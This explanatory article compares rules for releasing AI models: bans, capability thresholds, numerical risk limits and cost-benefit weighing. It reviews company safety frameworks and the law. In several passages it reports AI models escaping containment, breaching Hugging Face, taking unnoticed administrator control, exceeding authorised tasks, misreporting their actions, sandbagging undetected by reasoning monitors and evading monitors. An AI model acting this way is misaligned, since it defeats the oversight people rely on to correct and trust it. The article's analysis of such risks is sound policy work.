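# Risk tolerance in releasing AI systems: bounded-risk releases versus blanket prohibitions

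## What is decided when an AI model is released, and what kinds of rule decide it?

After training a model, an AI company has to decide who may use it. The company can keep the model internal, give access to a small group of outsiders, sell access to everyone, or publish the model itself for anyone to copy. Wider access brings more benefit and revenue, but it also reaches more people who might use the model to write malware or get help with a biological weapon. Companies, and lately governments, have written rules for this decision. Some rules forbid release outright under stated conditions, while others allow it if the risk stays within a limit or if the benefits outweigh the risk. The rules differ in their risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept in return for benefits, including knowledge.

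For some years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, launching a model meant opening it to everyone. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), an article in the Spanish technology press, reports that companies now release their most capable models first to users they trust, and to everyone else later or perhaps never.

### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release options by access, from a system that nobody outside the developer can access to one that anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a similar scale with seven levels. Five levels are enough for the decisions discussed here.

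| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own software agents | Whatever the company chooses to log | Yes, unless someone steals a copy |
| Invited testers | Outside specialists looking for faults before launch | Their requests and their written findings | Yes, by ending access |
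| Vetted partners | Organisations that the company or a government has approved | Requests from known customers | Yes, account by account |
| General access | Any customer or member of the public, through an app or a programming interface | Requests, in volumes that mostly only automated monitors can read | Yes for future use, at a cost to customers |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing | No |

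A limited release gives a restricted group of outsiders, either testers or vetted partners, access to a model under conditions. A general release makes it available to any customer or member of the public. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted partners with US government approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). When access is limited to vetted partners, a developer can closely monitor how the model is used. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes monitoring built for hacking tasks, checks that the model's behaviour matches what each customer is permitted to do, and a default rule that requests come from approved networks.

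The company also chooses which version each group gets. According to Xataka, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. A safeguard here is any measure that reduces harm from a model, such as misuse filters, user vetting, monitoring or protection against theft.

A developer can withdraw a model as long as it runs on the developer's own computers. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Withdrawal stops further use, but it cannot undo an attack that a user has already carried out, and it causes more disruption when more customers have built on the model.

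Publishing a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, is a different kind of release because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats publication as the critical boundary, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a determined misuser will find a copy elsewhere. Weights can also get out earlier than the developer intended. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

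A company that refuses to release a model can still use it internally, which carries risk too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often run internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about release decisions.

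### Who makes the decision

A release decision usually starts with evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Zhang lists three main methods for evaluating misuse risks: automated tests, red-teaming (experts attack the model to find its weak points) and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. A safety team writes up the results and recommends what to do next. If the team finds the risk too high, engineers add safeguards and the team assesses the model again.

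The recommendation then goes to a responsible officer or a committee, and from there to the chief executive or the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one version of this process from Anthropic's policy of the time. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" received a report on the model's capabilities and made the decision. Before going ahead, they shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

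Hardly anyone outside a company checks its judgement that a model's risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that judgement before release. The United States has since moved some way towards one. O'Brien describes a June 2026 executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release, though developers take part voluntarily.

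Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model did not reliably stay within the tasks its users had authorised or accurately report what it had done. OpenAI continued it only as a line of research.

### Four rules applied to one model

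People who disagree about a release often agree about the test results. Suppose, for example, that a model called Heron is very good at finding flaws in software. In tests, it breaks into a well-defended practice network without human help in three runs out of ten. The company has added misuse filters, which stop 97% of harmful test requests. Its analysts most fear a cyberattack costing about $10 billion. They estimate the chance that someone uses Heron to cause one within a year at 4% under general release without the filters, 0.5% under general release with them, and 0.05% if only fifty vetted security teams get access, with the filters on.

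The 0.5% is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. It is also an absolute risk, because it includes all the risk Heron poses, even if an attacker could have used other tools. Suppose that in four cases out of five the attacker would have managed just as well with a rival's model. Heron's marginal risk, the part it adds to what other available models already pose, is then 0.1%. Companies disagree about what to subtract. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing a new model with human performance, with their own previous model or with a competitor's, and each comparison gives a different answer.

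A **flat ban**, or blanket prohibition, forbids a class of releases whatever the size of the risk or the expected benefit. Suppose the rule is that no model that can break into a defended network unaided may go to anyone outside the company. Heron can, so the company must refuse even the fifty security teams, and the 0.05% figure does not affect the decision. Some bans rest on zero tolerance, the standard under which any chance of a given harm is enough to refuse. Others rest on the more modest claim that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to argue about it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that bans also exist in law, such as the EU AI Act's prohibition of a category of "unacceptable risk" systems.

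**A capability threshold with required safeguards.** Under this rule, a model with Heron's hacking ability may be released only if its filters stop at least 99 of every 100 harmful test requests. The threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers this requirement. Heron's filters stop 97, so the company has to hold the model, improve the filters and test again. Once Heron passes, it can go on general release. Most published company frameworks work roughly this way, though in some, a model that reaches a threshold can't be released at all, which amounts to a flat ban. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, because it shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is or who might want to cause it.

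Suppose a **bounded-risk limit** allows at most a 0.2% chance per year of the $10 billion attack, after safeguards. General release, at 0.5%, exceeds the limit, but the release to fifty teams is well under it and goes ahead. Older industries have numerical limits of this type. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Whether a release passes can depend on which risk the limit applies to. If Heron's company counts only marginal risk, the figure for general release is 0.1%, and it passes.

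In a **case-by-case weighing**, the company sets no fixed limit and compares expected gains with expected losses. Say that general release would bring benefits worth $300 million a year, largely from flaws that people find and fix. A 0.5% chance of a $10 billion loss is an expected loss of $50 million, which leaves $250 million. The limited release would bring $120 million in benefits against an expected loss of $5 million, leaving $115 million, so the company would choose general release. But if the attack would cost $100 billion, general release would lose $200 million while the limited release would still gain $70 million, and the company would choose the limited release. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and this sensitivity to the estimated loss is one reason to agree with them.

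So, depending on the rule, the same test results can lead a company to withhold Heron, delay it until engineers fix a filter, release it to fifty security teams or put it on sale. The rules also differ in how much a company has to know to apply them. The ban and the threshold require only facts that a test can supply, while the limit and the weighing require a probability. The 0.5% in the example is far more exact than any figure a real safety team could defend today.

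### Two ways to be wrong

Under any of these rules, a company can release a model it should have held (a wrong approval) or hold one it should have released (a wrong refusal). A stricter rule leads to fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals.

Drug regulators can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a beneficial one, and the two errors get very different treatment. In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a swine flu vaccine that turned out to cause temporary paralysis in a small number of patients. An article from the Hoover Institution describes the press attacks, public anger and congressional hearings that follow such mistakes. A wrongly delayed drug, by contrast, is "usually a media non-event", according to an article from the Cato Institute. *The Invisible Graveyard*, by the blogger tompandolfi, quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who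 could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. All three pieces argue that the FDA is too cautious, so their view of which error is more common should be discounted somewhat, but their point that harmful approvals are more visible holds without it.

A wrong approval is easier to notice because it has victims, a date and a named product, while the people harmed by a wrong refusal never learn that something could have helped them. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google said that early testing of its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw, missed by earlier models, in software that hospitals use worldwide. If nobody had used Argon to check that software and criminals had found the flaw first, the headlines would have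 been about the criminals rather than the decision not to use the model.

Outsiders cannot tell a wrong refusal to release a model from a right one. OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-6.1 Astra, but there will be no record of customer use to settle the question. Wrong approvals can also stay hidden, especially in AI, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, harms are often difficult to trace to particular design choices. Investigators would probably trace the cause of a major cyberattack, but they might not trace the cause of a slow rise in fraud.

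### The central difficulty

The choice of rule matters mainly because tests before release are unreliable, so a company cannot simply measure the risk and then decide. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

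Part of the missing evidence can come only from use. If fifty security teams worked with Heron for three months, the company would learn how often people try to misuse it, which filters fail, and whether the 0.5% estimate was sensible or out by a factor of ten. The flat ban prevents any harm those teams might do or let happen, but it also prevents anyone from finding out how large that harm would have been. The company then knows no more when it comes to its next, stronger model.

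Release may still be the wrong choice. Some of the evidence would be the disaster itself, and a company that had published its model's weights could learn that it had been wrong and be unable to do anything about it. Supporters of flat bans and supporters of bounded-risk rules disagree about how much risk a company should accept to gain this knowledge, and whether it can gain it from a step it can still reverse.

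## What do AI companies' written rules allow?

None of the leading AI companies has published a risk limit like the 0.2% a year in the Heron example. They publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they worry about, the safeguards they want once a model has those abilities, and the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough. How much risk a company may take depends mostly on how it words the standard those safeguards must meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep risk below an acceptable level. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

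| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What blocks a release? | Safeguards too weak to keep risk acceptable | Nothing automatic, except in a few scenarios that depend on competitors | Safeguards too weak to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Is the risk limit a number? | No | No | No |
| Do benefits count? | Not in the test itself | Yes | Not in the test itself |
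| Do limited releases get separate treatment? | Yes, access controls and monitoring can replace the toughest testing | Trusted users can get exemptions from filters | Vetted users can get a more permissive version |
| Who has the final word? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases | Company leadership, with a board committee overseeing it |

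### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, paired levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This capability threshold would have acted as a flat ban until the required safeguards were in place.

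The promise lasted until 2026, but Anthropic loosened the rules around it well before then. Version 1 required tests every three months, a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the point of danger. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced the other two figures with general requirements. Anthropic explained that evaluation science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also admits, in an online log of changes to the policy, that some of its tests in the first year were not designed to establish the buffer and that it finished one round of testing three days late.

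Version 2.0 also downgraded the threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Crossing it would originally have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that only triggers more testing. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but Anthropic was judging its own requirements, and it had written several of the numbers before it knew how to measure what they referred to.

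Even under the old promise, limited releases faced easier requirements. From version 2.0 of its policy onwards, Anthropic required safeguards for general access to withstand intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and release to sufficiently trusted users, it instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring. A company could therefore learn from a small group of users before building the safeguards needed for general access.

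By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. Tests alone could no longer show whether a model had reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, while critics regard it as a broken promise. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning is that one developer pausing alone might not make the world safer.

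The difference is clearest in the policy's example of a model that could stand in for one of the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop most routine operations by the world's best hacking organisations. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to the most likely routes to such a weapon, to identify the most worrying of those routes and to share policy ideas with governments. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back if it failed to meet the required standard.

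Under version 3, Anthropic's duty to the public is mostly to explain itself. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering the models it has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Each report sets out how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the absolute risk that remains. It must also include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Because the reports follow a calendar, they often cover models that customers already have. Anthropic analyses a newly released model separately only if it is significantly more capable than the models already analysed in public.

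Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the earlier policy required them to share the decision with both bodies before going ahead. Both bodies must now also approve any report that relies heavily on the risk other companies' models already pose. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information an independent researcher would need. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come after the decision.

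This is the case-by-case weighing from the Heron example, except that the policy doesn't oblige the company to withhold a model if the benefits fail to justify the risks. It requires only an explanation of whether they do. It also sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify a very large risk. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, and version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. It has also retained some firm commitments, including one to maintain filters against requests for help with known chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as its original ones.

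Anthropic says the new reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not require them to give a number. The Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, an immediate forerunner from February 2026, put the chance that the model's own misbehaviour would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". A reader who would accept odds of one in a million but not one in a thousand cannot tell from that phrase whether to object.

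Heron would not trigger any threshold in version 3.4, because the table of thresholds covers known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic still restricts hacking, for example through the extra cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, but it has not published a hacking threshold that outsiders could hold it to.

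### What OpenAI's thresholds require

OpenAI still uses ability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needs, a structure that Anthropic gave up. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing a model that reaches this threshold in the biological and chemical category or in cybersecurity. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

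The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no number for how likely such harm may be. The $10 billion attack that Heron's analysts feared falls well short of this definition, though OpenAI notes that its other safety measures also cover lesser harms. Heron would probably rate High for cybersecurity, because it can break into a defended network without help. Whether its filters would then be enough is a matter of judgement.

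Three bodies are involved in that judgement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. Company leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The stated reason for releasing models at all is their benefits, but the test does not weigh them against the risk.

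When this version came out, the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the framework's clearer structure but objected that it was not "much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. The objection mattered little as long as no model reached the upper threshold. For Critical cyber ability, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. So in April 2025, nobody outside the company could know what requirements a Critical model would have to meet.

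### How a "Critical" model went on sale

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model called Astra. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

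OpenAI concluded from later tests that Astra met the threshold. Its experts gave the model a browser and an operating system to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, reports that Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they had Astra adapt the attack, which succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra also took control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a less complete ability. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the cautious approach and gave more weight to its own experts' more worrying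 result.

OpenAI's reported actions only partly matched the framework's order to halt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach in July, and it held back a large training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The halt was due to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company gives no date for that. In the same month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI nevertheless released Astra under the thresholds in the 2025 version.

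On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against well-protected critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. Neither requirement included a maximum failure rate.

The company put several layers of protection around the model:

- Astra itself refuses harmful requests more reliably. On a set of adversarial hacking prompts it refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still got through, in a test that left out the other layers.
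- Automated monitors scan conversations for hacking and biological content and block high-risk answers. For accounts that look suspicious, the model refuses a wider range of requests.
- A second monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop a task.
- Only vetted users get the version with advanced hacking abilities.

Testing partly supported these claims. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing attacks, and the company added defences against them. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

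The evidence for the monitoring was weaker. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading only its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases on a test of dangerous knowledge. The OpenAI card concludes that if the model tried to do this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Although Astra underperformed on instruction rather than by choice, the finding weakens any rule that depends on a model's test scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice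 immediately.

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal Safeguards Report. Only a summary of the report is public because the full text might help attackers. The model also went through the White House's voluntary review, and chief executive Sam Altman said officials asked for no changes.

On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access within days. OpenAI was in effect releasing two versions of one model. The ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. The general public got a Critical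 model with most of its Critical abilities blocked, while vetted defenders got access to those abilities. Because the underlying model is the same, the arrangement depends on the filters working.

OpenAI sometimes applies its vague standard strictly, as when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers.

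OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and offered the model through its work and coding products and to developers (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as rating the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and, for the first time in a model OpenAI had released, High for AI self-improvement. The self-improvement rating means that the model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Under the 2025 framework, this rating requires tighter security but no new safeguards on what customers can do.

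On some measures, it was harder to be confident that the newer model was safe. OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals after its resistance to jailbreaks declined, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. thezvi credits the company for reporting this plainly but doubts that the protections would be enough "if it mattered most." Ten weeks after the first Critical release, a Critical rating determined which protections a model was sold with, but no longer prevented its sale.

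### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also relies on thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. An internal governance body has to accept the argument before the company launches the model externally. The company has not attached a probability to "manageable", so its reviewers, much like OpenAI's, have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

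Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 put more weight on what a model would let someone do. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophes if the company could not reduce the danger. A model that gave significant help towards such a catastrophe would stay with a small research team until safeguards brought the risk down to moderate. This second rule was close to a flat ban on outside access, and it would have excluded the kind of vetted partners who received Daybreak Blue. Meta also said it would consider benefits along with risks, and it left the decision to senior leaders.

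Only xAI set numerical limits for releases. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The framework also allowed xAI to limit a model's full functions to trusted partners.

These figures are easy to check, but they measure how often a model fails a test, not how likely anyone is to be harmed. If each rewording of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer doesn't give the attacker a working weapon. To turn the pass mark into a risk limit, xAI would also need to estimate how many people try, how persistent they are and what else they need to cause harm.

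### How the frameworks scored on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in safety-critical industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance.

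Companies score higher in the study if they resemble aviation or nuclear power, where engineers can draw on decades of failure records. An AI company could fairly reply that a made-up probability is no better than an honest description in words. That defence is weaker against the graders' other criteria, such as describing in advance which outcomes the company would refuse to risk. The grades apply to the 2025 texts, so they do not cover Anthropic's rewrite, version 3. That version removed the promise of an acceptable level of risk and added no limit in its place, so it is unlikely to score better on this point, though its reporting duties might earn marks elsewhere.

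### What the law adds

Lawmakers took much of their approach, including its gaps, from the companies. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The most demanding text is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must set criteria in advance for accepting risk, including measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on a model's abilities. It may proceed with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The code is a bounded-risk rule in form, but each company chooses its own bound. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety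 and security, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It defines catastrophic risk by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so Heron's feared attack would count, although it falls short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the law does not cap the risk, so a developer can comply by publishing a permissive framework and following it. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Strict promises now expose companies to penalties that vague ones avoid, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

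Companies increasingly address these laws in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU code, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate from its scaling policy, which does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk.

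New York came closest to a legal prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could then have overruled the developer's own framework on what risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban on deployment and brought the bill close to California's law.

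## How can the risk of a limited release be kept within a set bound?

Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft have used numerical risk limits for decades. To keep a limited release within such a limit, an AI company would need to estimate the release's risk and have controls that keep the risk down even if the estimate is wrong.

### How regulators set a limit

A risk limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed the limits in several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. That may be why so many regulators set the limit on an individual's yearly risk of death at one in a million. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000, the yearly probability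 they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Much of that gap probably comes from different judgements about what risks society should accept, so better engineering data would not close it.

Safety rules usually require worse accidents to be rarer. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sets targets for the radiation dose that a fault could give someone outside a plant. The target is 1 millisievert for faults that occur more often than once in 1,000 years, 10 for those between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for anything rarer. Koessler and colleagues quote a steeper rule from the Dutch nuclear industry, under which an accident that kills 10 × N people may have a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵/N². That limit is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths (N = 1) and one in 10 million for 100 deaths (N = 10). Because ten times the deaths requires a probability a hundred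 times lower, the allowed expected number of deaths also falls as accidents get bigger.

Heron, the invented hacking model, had a limit of 0.2% a year on the chance of a $10 billion attack. Its company might want a matching limit for a $100 billion attack. It could choose 0.02%, which keeps the expected loss at $20 million a year, or follow the Dutch slope and choose 0.002%. The stricter figure makes sense if one enormous disaster is worse than ten smaller ones with the same total damage. Regulators disagree about whether it is. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive has since withdrawn, told inspectors of major chemical sites that research had questioned giving large accidents this extra weight, and that they should go by expected deaths.

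Whoever sets the limit also has to decide which harms to count together. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company with separate limits for ten kinds of attack could meet them all and still run ten times the risk that any single limit allows. Risk also adds up across models. If a company offered twelve models, each with an independent 0.2% chance per year of enabling the $10 billion attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 2.4%.

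### Reducing risk below the ceiling

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it meets the limit. British safety law therefore requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) names *Edwards v National Coal Board* as the key case. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road, and held that the risk had to be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. HSE later built the principle into its approach to nuclear power, then increasingly applied that approach to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits.

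The approach divides risks into three bands. Above the ceiling, an operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the lowest band, it only has to follow up-to-date good practice. In the middle band, it must look for further measures and take them unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE expressed this as a ratio of cost to benefit, which is at least 1 throughout the middle band and rises towards the ceiling, where HSE mentions 10 as a suggested maximum.

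Heron's release to fifty security teams carried a 0.05% risk, well under the 0.2% limit, so a company that looked only at the limit would not spend more to reduce it. Suppose that analysts who read all of the teams' requests would reduce the risk to 0.02%. For a $10 billion attack, this would avoid $3 million a year in expected losses. At a ratio of 1, the company would have to hire the analysts if they cost up to $3 million, and at a ratio of 10, if they cost up to $30 million.

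HSE also expects operators to follow authoritative good practice whatever their own risk estimates show, so that they can't use a convenient calculation to justify dropping a standard safeguard. AI companies would benefit from the same rule, but they have little settled good practice to follow. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as severely limited, partly because many are so new. Critics in older industries also call ALARP vague and say it stifles innovation.

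### Why an estimate should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are right in principle. A risk limit addresses harm directly instead of through a proxy. It also lets a company compare the risks of hacking and biological weapons in the same units, so it doesn't spend heavily on the smaller danger. If the company sets the limit before it sees the results, it cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

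Their main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any industry. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. A strict limit also tempts a company to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it could easily find plausible assumptions to support one. One remedy they suggest is to split a scenario into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have different people estimate each step.

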